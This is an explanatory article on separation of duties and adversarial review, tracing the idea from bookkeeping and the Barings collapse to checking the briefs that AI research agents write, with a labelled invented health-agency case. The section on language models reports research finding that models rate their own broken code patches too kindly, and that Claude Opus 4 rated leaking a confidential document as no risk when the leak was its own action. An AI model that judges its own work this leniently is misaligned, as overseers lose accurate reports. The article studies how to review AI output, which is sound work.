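# Separation of duties and adversarial review in AI-assisted research and decisions

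## What separation of duties and adversarial review mean

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no single person or system can both produce a result and approve it. Accountants and banks relied on it long before computers existed, and computer scientists took it up in the 1970s. Adversarial review means deliberately searching for errors, omissions and rival explanations in collected material and in the conclusions drawn from it. A study or policy brief needs both checks because its facts may be false, or they may be true and still not support the conclusion.

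Both practices have a new use now that AI systems search the literature and write briefs for people who must act on them. They usually have no time to repeat the reading, so someone else has to check whether the sources exist, whether they contain what the brief attributes to them, and whether the conclusion follows.

### Bookkeeping and banking

On the landed estates of medieval Britain, an auditor (literally a "hearer") listened as someone read out the accounts, and checked for the lord that the steward had been neither negligent nor dishonest. Later, businesses also divided duties within the daily work. Accountants distinguish four functions: authorising a payment, holding the money, recording the payment, and reconciling the record with what is actually in the account. A clerk who performs all four can steal money and hide the theft with a false entry, but if another clerk keeps the record,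 the thief needs that clerk's help to hide it.

The same arrangement catches honest mistakes. Whoever compares the books with the bank statement will notice that a payment of £1,900 was entered as £9,100. Hay (1993), in *Internal control*, traces how professional accounting bodies came to define such arrangements. The American Institute of Accountants' 1936 definition of "internal check and control" already covered both theft and mistakes. It included the measures a company adopts to safeguard its cash and other assets and to check the clerical side of its bookkeeping. Hay also found that auditors grew more interested in these controls around the middle of the century partly because testing every transaction had become too expensive, and an auditor who could rely on a company's own controls could test fewer.

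Banks apply the idea to single transactions and call it maker-checker. One employee, the maker, enters a transfer, and a second, the checker, must confirm it before it goes through. Bankers also use the term "four-eyes principle". In one edition of the Basel Core Principles, a set of standards for bank supervisors published by the Bank for International Settlements, that term covers segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures. The same edition requires back-office and control staff to have enough expertise and authority to act as an effective check on the staff who bring in business. A checker who cannot understand a transaction, or cannot refuse it, provides little protection.

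Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 after failing to separate duties in this way. Nick Leeson was head trader at its futures subsidiary in Singapore and also ran the back office, which processes the paperwork of trading. He could therefore make unauthorised trades and falsify the records. Kenneth Clarke, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament what the official inquiry had found (Hansard, 1995). Cumulative losses were more than £20 million at the end of 1993, more than £200 million a year later, and £827 million after the collapse. Barings' internal auditors had recommended in 1994 that Leeson, as a trader, should not run the back office, but the bank did not act on their advice. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) gives a total loss of £927 million, which includes the cost of closing out his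 positions.

Barings lacked two different checks. The first was testing records against their source. London sent money to Singapore without reconciling the requests to any known trading position, and Clarke told Parliament that if managers had examined the supporting information, they should have discovered that it was meaningless. The second was doubting the story as a whole. Managers believed that Leeson's authorised trading carried little risk, yet according to the Reserve Bank of Australia, they acknowledged at one point that it brought in over 60 per cent of the revenue of the bank's worldwide derivatives operations. Nobody pressed the question of how such safe trading could earn so much, though they could have done so without proof of a false entry.

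The inquiry counted clear segregation of duties as fundamental to any effective control system. But a separate back office might not have saved the bank, because the inquiry also found muddled reporting lines, under which no one took responsibility for Leeson's activities.

### Computer security

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set out eight principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, separation of privilege, holds that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one. They credited Roger Needham with pointing out its relevance to computers in 1973. The two keys can go to different people, organisations or programs, so a key-holder need not be human. Once the keys are separated, one mishap or one act of treachery is not enough to open the lock. Saltzer and Schroeder gave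 bank safe-deposit boxes as an example. Another of the eight principles, least privilege, gives each user and program only the powers that the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or an error.

In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published a model for keeping a company's data correct. Only approved programs may change important data, and each program must take the data from one consistent state to another. The system holds a list of which user may run which program on which data. Whoever certifies an entry on that list may not run the program it covers. Each program also logs enough for someone to reconstruct what it did. Data from outside is treated as untrusted, and a program must either convert it into valid data or reject it. In October 1987 specialists met in Waltham, Massachusetts, to work towards a model of information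 integrity. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, Clark and Wilson's paper prompted the meeting.

Separation of duties largely carries over to research. A sentence from a web page is untrusted input, and it should not enter a brief as fact until someone other than its finder has checked it and recorded the check. But the check is often less certain in research. A program can prove that two columns of figures balance, whereas a person or AI system has to judge whether a study of adults supports a claim about children, and may judge wrongly.

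### What an AI research agent does

An AI research agent is a language model (a program that generates text) connected to tools such as a search engine and a page reader. The model receives a question and generates a search request. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then generates its next request, perhaps to open a paper from the results, and the process repeats until it produces a brief. On a large topic, several agents may split the reading while another merges their notes.

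One such run, or one conversation with a user, is a session. The context is all the text available to the model at a given moment: its instructions, the user's messages, the pages it has opened and its own earlier drafts. The model otherwise has only what it retained from training. The context has a maximum size, so during a long session the software may replace older material with a summary. A sentence in the brief may therefore rest on the paper itself, a summary of it, or the model's training alone, and a reader cannot tell which from the wording. Agents also sometimes cite papers that do not exist.

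A fresh session is a new conversation that contains none of the exchange that produced the work. A model given the brief in a fresh session reads it much as an outside reader would, without the notes and half-finished reasoning behind it.

### The example: a health agency and an AI triage tool

This example is invented, including every study and number in it. A health agency is deciding whether to buy an AI triage tool, software that uses patients' symptoms to rank how urgently they need care. AI agents have read 40 studies and written a brief that recommends the purchase. The brief makes 100 factual claims, of which 10 are wrong. Two cite studies that do not exist. Four give a wrong figure, such as the result for adults instead of the result for all patients. The other four overstate their source, for example by claiming that the tool reduces waiting times when the study reported only that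 it "may reduce" them.

Nobody at the agency knows that there are 10 errors, or where they are. Spot checks offer less protection than one might expect. If the agency's director picks five of the 100 claims at random and looks them up, the chance that all five are correct is

(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.58.

More often than not, then, the director would find nothing wrong and might reasonably come away trusting the brief.

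### The five roles

Dividing this work properly takes five roles.

| Role | Work | At the health agency |
|---|---|---|
| Gatherer | Searches for evidence and drafts claims from it | The AI agents that read the 40 studies |
| Checker | Tests whether each claim matches its source | An analyst, a program, or an AI system in a fresh session |
| Challenger | Looks for the strongest case against the conclusions | An emergency doctor and an AI system, both with instructions to argue against the purchase |
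| Adjudicator | Decides which objections stand after the gatherer has replied | A senior analyst who had no part in the brief |
| Decision-maker | Acts on the reviewed material and answers for the result | The director |

Several challengers working together form a red team. The roles describe work, not job titles, so a small office can combine some of them, and the analyst who checks one brief may gather evidence for the next. But the person who gathers the evidence should not also approve the result. Similarly, under the Basel Committee's *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026), a bank's internal auditors do not operate its controls, and they wait for a cooling-off period before auditing work they used to be responsible for.

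The collapse of Barings is a reason to keep the adjudicator, which is probably the easiest of the five roles to leave out. The bank's internal auditors raised the right objection months before the collapse, and nothing changed. An objection has an effect only if one person has to rule on it and another has to act on the ruling.

### Verification and adversarial review

Verification means testing a claim against its source or data. The checker opens the study, finds the passage and compares it with the brief. The question is narrow, and two careful people would usually agree on the answer.

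In adversarial review, a challenger starts with the conclusion, assumes for the sake of argument that it is wrong, and looks for the reason, such as a study that the gatherer missed, a comparison that nobody made, or another cause that would produce the same figures. The launch procedure for American Minuteman missiles shows how different this can be from checking that something is authentic. The crew compares the code in a launch order with a code from a sealed envelope, and a match establishes that the order is genuine but not that it is sane.

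The same gap appears in research, though less dramatically. Suppose three of the 90 correct claims in the agency's brief are that a hospital installed the triage tool in January, that its average waiting time was 62 minutes in the year before, and that it was 48 minutes in the year after. The brief concludes that the tool cut waiting by 14 minutes. A checker finds all three facts in the study and passes them. A challenger asks what else changed that year and learns that a new walk-in clinic had opened nearby and was drawing patients away from every emergency department in the city. At a neighbouring hospital without the tool, the average wait also fell by 14 minutes, from 65 to 51. The comparison leaves none of the drop to attribute to the tool, so the brief's conclusion is wrong even though all three cited facts are accurate.

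More checking of the same kind would not have helped, because the decisive figure came from a hospital that the brief never mentioned. Conversely, a challenger who trusts the numbers in a brief can base a clever objection on a figure that the gatherer copied wrongly.

### Recall and precision

Two measures describe how well a reviewer works. Recall is the share of real errors that the reviewer finds. Precision is the share of the reviewer's objections that are correct.

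Suppose a checker reviews the agency's 100 claims, 10 of which are wrong, and objects to 12. Eight of the objections identify real errors, and the other four are to correct claims. Recall is 8 out of 10, or 80 per cent, and precision is 8 out of 12, or about 67 per cent. If the adjudicator sorts the objections correctly and the gatherer repairs the eight errors, the brief still has 100 claims, two of them wrong. If the agency instead deletes every claim the checker objected to, it keeps 88 claims, two of them wrong, and loses four true ones.

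Recall and precision can each mislead when used alone. A checker who objects to all 100 claims has a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of 10 per cent, but hasn't helped the agency tell which claims are wrong. Plain accuracy is an even worse guide, because a checker who passes every claim without opening any of the studies is 90 per cent accurate with a recall of zero. Recall and precision also ignore how much an error matters, so a wrong launch date for the tool counts the same as a wrong rate of missed heart attacks.

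Recall is also harder to measure than precision. Measuring precision only requires someone to examine the reviewer's objections, but measuring recall requires the total number of errors, which nobody knows outside an invented example. Recall can be estimated by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, and counting how many the reviewer catches. The estimate is fair if the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as the natural ones. Recall is even harder to measure for adversarial review, because no one can list every flaw in an argument.

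### The order of work

The steps below depend on one another. A checker can work quickly only if the gatherer has noted where each fact came from, and challengers waste effort if the figures behind a conclusion later change.

1. Before the search begins, the agency gives the checking to someone other than the gatherer, and picks a checker likely to make different mistakes.
2. The gatherer collects the evidence and enters every factual claim in a claim ledger, a list that gives the source, the exact place in the source and the state of the check.
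3. The agency freezes the brief, fixing one version so that all reviewers see the same text and any later change shows.
4. The checker tests each claim against its source, and the gatherer corrects what is wrong.
5. The challengers attack the conclusions of the corrected version, which the agency has frozen again.
6. The gatherer replies, and the adjudicator decides which objections stand.
7. At each step the people and systems involved add to a verification record: what they checked, against what, how, and with what result. An outsider can audit the work from it.
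8. The director reads the brief together with the objections that survived, and decides whether to buy the tool.

An agency that regularly makes such decisions will also want standing rules on who fills each role and some idea of which steps are worth the effort.

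## Why the gatherer should not be the only checker

Separation of duties exists partly to stop people like Nick Leeson, who falsified records on purpose. Most gatherers have nothing to hide, but even honest people and well-built AI systems need a separate checker unless they can reliably find their own mistakes. If they could, the health agency could save money by letting its agents check their own brief. Experimenters have tested this by showing people and language models their own work as if it came from somewhere else. Both often judged it more strictly, and were better at telling good work from bad, than when it was presented as their own.

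### People checking their own work

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, and more readily notice, evidence that fits what one already believes. It affects a gatherer during both the search and the check. New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) reported that people tend to choose sources that support their own views. An analyst who expects the triage tool to work may search for "triage software reduces waiting times" and never for "triage software missed heart attack". When checking a claim, the same analyst looks through a study for the sentence that supports it, then stops reading.

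Commitment can also bias the gatherer. People keep investing in a failing course of action because they started it, and they remember the options they chose more favorably than the ones they rejected. An analyst who has built a recommendation on one study has a reason to hope the study holds up.

Writers may also misread their own drafts by seeing what they meant to write, such as "may reduce" where the page has only "reduces". The evidence for this is mixed. Psychologists have found that students spot fewer errors in their own essays than in a stranger's, but later proofreading experiments did not reliably find a difference.

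The evidence about arguments is better. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) got people to judge their own arguments as if a stranger had written them. They asked 237 people to solve five short logic problems and give a reason for each answer. The participants then saw every problem again, with a reminder of their own answer next to an answer and a reason from "another participant". On one problem, the reminder showed an answer that the participant had never given, and the answer and reason attributed to the other participant were really the participant's own.

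When the experimenters explained the trick afterwards, 53 per cent of the participants said they had noticed it. Among the rest, 56 per cent had rejected their own argument. They rejected 66 per cent of their arguments for wrong answers, but only 41 per cent of those for right answers.

A second experiment, with 174 people, produced similar figures (69 and 43 per cent) and also tested how critical people are while they write. Participants gave a quick answer, then wrote a reason for it and could change their minds. On the problem that the experimenters later manipulated, 17 per cent of those with a wrong answer changed it, as did 13 per cent of those with a right one, a difference that chance could easily explain. Writing out their reasons did almost nothing to help people tell their good answers from their bad ones, but they did much better a few minutes later, when they thought they were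 reading someone else's reasons.

The result has two weaknesses. The analysis excludes roughly half the participants, and those who had answered correctly were more likely to notice the trick and be excluded. The trick also changed two things at once, because participants believed both that the argument was someone else's and that they had given a different answer. Trouche and colleagues point out that people examine an argument only superficially when they agree with its conclusion, whoever wrote it. So a colleague who already wants the triage tool may check the brief about as gently as its author would. A second person has some distance from the work, but the agency also needs someone who is prepared to disagree.

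### One screener or two

The best measurements from real research work come from systematic reviews, which try to find and combine every relevant study on a question. A search can return thousands of papers. Screeners discard those that look irrelevant from their titles and abstracts, then read the rest in full. Most organisations that produce these reviews recommend that two people screen independently. Research on this practice gives an idea of how much a single screener misses, but it cannot isolate the effect of attachment to one's own work, because it compares one reader with two rather than an author with an outsider.

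*Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial in which 280 volunteers each screened 100 abstracts on either a drug or a public health topic. Their 24,942 decisions about 2,000 abstracts were checked against two published systematic reviews. On average, one screener missed 13 per cent of the relevant studies (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 19 per cent), while two screeners together missed 3 per cent (1 to 5 per cent).

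Suppose the health agency's agents screened as well as one of these volunteers, and all 40 studies they read were relevant. There would then have been about 46 relevant studies (40 ÷ 0.866), and the agents would have left six unread. Two screeners would have missed about one of the 46.

A second screener adds work beyond the extra screening hours. One volunteer correctly discarded 79 per cent of the irrelevant abstracts, but two together discarded only 69 per cent, as one would expect if a paper is kept whenever either of them wants to keep it. Someone then has to read the additional papers in full.

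Experienced reviewers can miss fewer studies when they screen alone. Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues (2019), in *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, collected four evaluations covering 23 single screenings by nine people. The median proportion of missed studies was 5 per cent overall, 3 per cent for the six experienced reviewers and 13 per cent for the three with less experience. But individual screenings ranged from no misses to 58 per cent, when a reviewer missed 11 of the 19 relevant studies. An agency that relies on one screener doesn't know in advance how many studies that person will miss.

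A missed study does less harm if including it would not have changed the conclusion. For seven of the 23 screenings, the evaluators had recalculated the results without the studies that the screener missed. The findings changed substantially in three screenings, all done by the same less experienced reviewer. The effect was negligible or nil in the other four, which were done by experienced reviewers.

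Waffenschmidt, Sieben and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools*, then tested single screening at the German institute that assesses medical treatments. Three people independently screened the results of each of 11 searches. Working alone, they missed 29 studies. Other sources, such as trial registries and papers' reference lists, would have supplied 24 of these, and the other five made no difference to any conclusion. This time experience did not help. After adjustment for group size, the most experienced screeners had wrongly excluded 2.2 times as many studies as those with average experience, and the researchers did not investigate why.

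Two screeners can also miss the same studies. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* (Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues, 2022) describes a review in which paired screeners discarded 11 of 134 relevant publications because their titles and abstracts contained too little information. The reviewers recovered all 11 from the reference lists of studies they had included. A third person reading the same titles and abstracts would probably have discarded them too.

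Whether a second screener is worth the money therefore depends on the task. Affengruber and colleagues estimate that single screening saves about 60 per cent of the time. Some decisions are also easy enough for one person. *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* reports that a scheme kept 98 to 100 per cent of relevant studies while letting one reviewer discard a paper that failed several criteria, or that failed a fairly objective one. A study of rats clearly does not belong in a review of human patients, but whether a hospital's software counts as "AI triage" is a matter of judgment, so a second opinion is more useful there.

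### Language models and their own turn

Context and training can bias a language model's review of its own work, even though it has no reputation to protect. A draft that the model has just written sits near the notes and half-finished reasoning that led to it, and this earlier material can pull later judgments towards itself. If the notes already attribute the 14-minute drop in waiting to the triage tool, a review in the same session starts from that assumption. Markers in a chat also show which parts came from the user and which from the model, and a model may treat a sentence differently depending on whose turn it appears in.

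*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) isolated the effect of the markers by putting the same mistake, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own turn, with the surrounding text unchanged. The model then continued from there. If a model corrects the mistake in the user's message but not in its own turn, lack of knowledge can't be the reason. The 2,047 test items ranged from trivial questions to mathematics problems with several steps.

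Tsui called the difference the self-correction blind spot and defined it as

blind spot = 1 − (share of items answered correctly with the error in the model's turn ÷ share answered correctly with it in the user's turn).

Suppose a model reaches the right answer on 80 of 100 items when the mistake is the user's, but on only 28 when the mistake is its own. Its blind spot is the proportional drop, 1 − 28/80, or 65 per cent. Tsui measured an average blind spot of 64.5 per cent across 14 open models (ones anyone can download) that answer without first writing out their reasoning.

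Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average, so the models had an ability they mostly weren't using. Tsui attributes this to the people who write example answers for training, who usually supply clean, finished ones that rarely show a writer stopping to correct a mistake. In the ordinary training sets that Tsui examined, the median example contained no words like "Wait" or "However". In two sets generated by reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, the medians were 30 and 170. When Tsui trained one small model further on 5,306 examples with many such corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76 per cent.

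Reasoning models, which now include most leading models, showed little or no blind spot. Tsui planted the errors, so the 64.5 per cent figure does not measure how often models overlook their own mistakes in ordinary use. In a separate test, Tsui took errors that models had made unprompted and failed to correct, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch many of the others, in which case moving the text to a new session would not help.

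*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studied how ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including reasoning models, judge their own finished work. In the part of the study with the clearest right answers, models wrote patches (small changes to a program) for real software problems and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. Automatic tests established which patches worked. The model gave its rating in the same response as the patch, in reply to a follow-up question, or in a new context where the patch appeared in the user's message.

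The researchers compared the ratings using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. A coin toss would score 0.5. The models scored 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 in reply to a follow-up question and 0.89 in the same response. They therefore ranked about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order in a new context, 8 in reply to a follow-up question and 11 in the same response.

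AUROC fell because the models raised their ratings of their own broken patches more than those of their working ones. Adding a point to every rating would have left AUROC unchanged, because the patches would have stayed in the same order. Some individual ratings moved much further. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but as 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action.

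Naming the author did not cause the bias. The researchers asked models to score a patch in a new context, telling them that they had written it, that another model had written it, or nothing about its origin. The average scores typically differed by less than half a point out of ten. So the health agency can tell a checker that the same model wrote the brief, as long as the checker works outside the conversation that produced it.

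More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias in the model that Khullar and colleagues tested for this. That is compatible with Tsui's result for reasoning models, because Tsui measured whether a model recovers from a mistake while still working on the answer, and Khullar and colleagues measured how it rates work it has finished. They also found that the bias in the code test disappeared when the patches in the model's turn had come from elsewhere, and AUROC was 0.99 in every position. A developer who tests a self-checking system only on other people's code could therefore wrongly conclude that it works. Their tasks were short, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a session long enough to read 40 studies.

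### A fresh session or a second look

Given these results, having the model review the finished work in a fresh session seems an easy remedy. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review* and found a smaller benefit than the results above might suggest.

Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 texts: ten short programs, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for presentations. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all, such as wrong numbers, contradictions and important omissions. The same model then reviewed every text under four conditions, three times each. Song scored the reviews by F1, a single figure that combines precision and recall and is low if either of them is low:

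F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The checker in the earlier example, with 80 per cent recall and 67 per cent precision, would have an F1 of 73 per cent. Song's reviewers scored far lower. The table gives the averages from the corrected paper, which leaves out one run of the single self-review because Song could not verify its records.

| Review | What the model had in its context | Recall | Precision | F1 |
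|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The text only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Single self-review | The whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The text and the request that produced it | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Second self-review | The whole conversation and the first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The fresh session clearly beat the second self-review (p = 0.004, where p is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two methods were equally good). It did not significantly beat a single self-review (p = 0.26), which found slightly more of the errors. Its lead over the fresh session that also had the original request just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). The first version of the paper claimed an advantage over all three, based on the first run, in which the fresh session reached an F1 of 37.2 per cent. In the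 other two runs, it scored 25.0 and 23.7 per cent.

Language complicates even the surviving result. The texts and the original session's reviews were in Korean, but the fresh sessions produced reviews in English. The model may reason better in English, but Song's program matched objections to planted errors by comparing them with Korean descriptions, so it may have given the English reviews too little credit. Nobody can tell from these data which effect was larger.

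All four kinds of review also missed more than 70 per cent of the planted errors. At that rate, a reviewer would find fewer than three of the ten errors in the health agency's brief. A fresh session that reviewed the draft of Song's own paper, for example, reported 15 errors, including summary figures that did not match the tables. A later session that focused on the references found that 7 of the 15 had invented or incorrect author names. The first reviewer had checked the numbers, logic and structure, but not whether the references named the right people.

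### The case for self-checking

Given these results, gatherers should still be allowed to check their own work. A single self-review did about as well as a fresh session in Song's experiment, and it is quick for people because they already have the study open and have read it once. The saving is less clear for language models. Song estimates that a review in a fresh session involves around 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), while the session that produced the work often holds more than 50,000, so continuing the old session can take more computation than starting a new one.

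The gatherer also knows what each sentence was meant to say. A gatherer who wrote that waiting times fell to 48 minutes may remember that the figure came from an appendix and covered only adults. An outsider has to work this out, and may object to a sound sentence. In experiments by Trouche and colleagues, participants rejected more than 40 per cent of their own correct arguments when they thought a stranger had written them. But a gatherer who knows what a vague sentence means may not notice that it is vague.

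Self-checking can also make work worse. Song cites earlier experiments in which language models, asked to reconsider an answer without new information, sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. A gatherer's check is safer if they compare the draft with something outside it, such as the page a figure came from, instead of just rereading it and asking whether it seems right. That comparison removes the easy mistakes before a second person spends time on them.

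### What a separate checker can find

A new checker would help more with some of the ten errors in the health agency's brief than with others. The simplest case is the two citations of nonexistent studies, where access to a search engine matters more than who does the checking. Neither the agent that wrote the brief nor a model in a fresh session will discover these errors by rereading it, but either would by searching for the studies.

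Finding the four wrong figures requires reading the original studies, and a separate checker has some advantage in doing so. An agent that reported the result for adults as the result for all patients may return to the same column and see the number it expects. A checker who starts from the words "all patients" has to find the column with that heading. The advantage is probably largest for the four overstated claims, where someone must judge whether "may reduce" supports "reduces". The experiments on people and on models both suggest that whoever wrote such a claim judges it leniently.

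A fresh session of the same model has the same gaps in its knowledge, which is a reason to consider using a different model as the checker. A human checker also has gaps and may share the gatherer's bias in favor of the tool. A separate checker will also raise some wrong objections, which the agency has to pay someone to sort out. Even so, the agency should let its agents check the brief first, then give the corrected brief and the studies to someone who had no part in writing the brief, and treat only that second check as approval.

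## Choosing a checker whose errors differ

A second reviewer helps only by catching errors the first would miss. If the health agency adds an analyst who makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it pays for a second review that finds no new errors, however careful both analysts are. When choosing a checker, the agency therefore needs to consider how much the candidates' misses overlap, as well as how many errors each one misses.

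### The errors that two reviewers leave

Suppose two reviewers check the same claims, and the agency follows up an objection from either of them. A wrong claim then survives only if both miss it. The share of wrong claims that survive is

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ is the share of wrong claims that the first reviewer misses, p₂ is the share that the second misses, and r is their error correlation. The correlation is 0 if their misses are unrelated, 1 if they miss exactly the same errors, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

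The formula follows from the definition of a correlation. For each wrong claim, a reviewer gets a score of 1 for missing it and 0 for catching it. The first reviewer's scores then have a mean of p₁ and a standard deviation of √(p₁(1 − p₁)), and the second's have the same with p₂. The product of the two scores for a claim is 1 only if both reviewers missed it, so the mean of the products is the joint miss rate. Subtracting p₁p₂ from that rate gives the covariance, and dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives r. Solving for the joint miss rate gives the formula. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies it to pairs of AI models that accept the same false claim.

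If each reviewer misses 30 per cent of the ten wrong claims in the agency's brief, one reviewer alone leaves three on average. If two reviewers' errors are unrelated, the probability that both miss a given wrong claim is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so adding the second reviewer cuts the average from three to 0.9. If the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.5, that probability is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195, and the second reviewer cuts the average only to about two.

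Ability still matters, because a reviewer who misses different errors may also miss more of them. If the agency replaces the second reviewer with one who misses half of all errors but has an error correlation of only 0.2 with the first, the joint miss rate is 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.229 ≈ 0.196. The pair again leaves about two errors, so the agency has gained nothing from the lower correlation.

In the screening trial described earlier, one screener missed 13.4 per cent of the relevant studies on average, and two together missed 2.5 per cent. If their errors had been unrelated, two together would have missed 0.134², or 1.8 per cent, so r is about (0.025 − 0.018) ÷ (0.134 × 0.866) ≈ 0.06. This suggests the screeners' errors were almost unrelated, but the estimate is only illustrative. The formula describes two particular reviewers looking at the same items, whereas the trial's figures are averages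 over many volunteers of differing ability and two topics. The estimate is also very uncertain, because the confidence interval for two screeners ran from 1 to 5 per cent, which corresponds to values of r from about −0.07 to 0.28 if the single rate stays at 13.4 per cent. Volunteers skimming abstracts are also a poor guide to how two people, or two AI models, would read a difficult table of results.

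### Separately written programs

The best-known test of whether people who work separately make unrelated errors comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions fail independently. Each of 27 students at two American universities wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and they could not discuss the work with each other.

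Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment, and 23 of them gave the right output in more than 99.9 per cent of the million tests that followed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when only about 126 joint failures would be expected from their individual failure rates if their errors were unrelated. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

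About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and students at both universities made them. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because a computer stores numbers with limited precision. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same place. When they asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar. They did not blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

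Knight and Leveson also warned that the result came from one small program and might not hold for others. Supporters of N-version programming still attacked the experiment, and the two researchers responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, when about 115 would be expected if their errors were unrelated. The most common mistake, which appeared across languages and in several companies' agents, was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. A few other shared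 failures came from an ambiguity in the specification.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 tests for a single program to 131 for a group of three that took the majority answer. Most of that gain came from outvoting a few bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests, while the worst group of three failed 419.

The health agency should expect the same pattern. If a study reports two waiting times under nearly identical labels, the agent that wrote the brief may pick the wrong one, and so may a checker who has never seen the agent's notes.

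### Errors that AI models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. Some of the excess is unsurprising, since one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. But models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An agency that buys the two most accurate models may therefore get two that tend to make the same errors.

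Kohli ran a test closer to a checker's job. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families (groups of related models) decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average error correlation was 0.39. Kohli converted this into an effective number of votes:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of models and r their average error correlation. Nine models at r = 0.39 are worth about 2.2 unrelated ones, and no number of models at that correlation can be worth more than 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of items and the best single model on 71.8 per cent. In two further sets of items the best single model beat the panel.

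The equivalent figure for human annotators was 5.8 effective votes. That comparison probably favours people, because Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 annotators as the right answer.

A majority vote is a poor way to use a panel for checking, because eight models that miss an error will outvote the one that catches it. In Kohli's main test, at least one of the nine models was right on all but 51 of 1,000 items. But on 659 items some models were right and others wrong, and someone would have to settle each of those.

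Changing a model's instructions does little to change which errors it makes. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems under three kinds of prompt, one of which asked for unconventional solutions. Changing the prompt had almost no effect on which tests the programs failed, while changing the model had a larger effect. Voting among five programs achieved 44 per cent of the improvement that unrelated errors would have allowed, but only 24 per cent when all five came from one model. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest value a problem permits.

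*SynthAVE* (2026) reports similar figures for a panel of 21 model and prompt combinations that judged labels for online shopping. Error correlation averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so the 21 combinations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one outperformed each of its members.

A checker built on a different kind of model may still make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. On the errors about which one such model, Jev, was most confident, ordinary language models gave the same answer as Jev 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for unrelated errors. Jev was far cheaper, so it may be worth using to save money, but it would not be much of a second opinion.

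### Does a model from another family help?

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems from nine benchmarks and judge solutions. They measured how much more often the accepted solutions were right than solutions overall. Accuracy improved most when the judge came from a different model family than the solver, less when it was another model from the same family, and least when a model judged its own solutions. The benefit shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. Reasoning models gained especially little from judging their own work, perhaps because they had already checked it while solving the problem.

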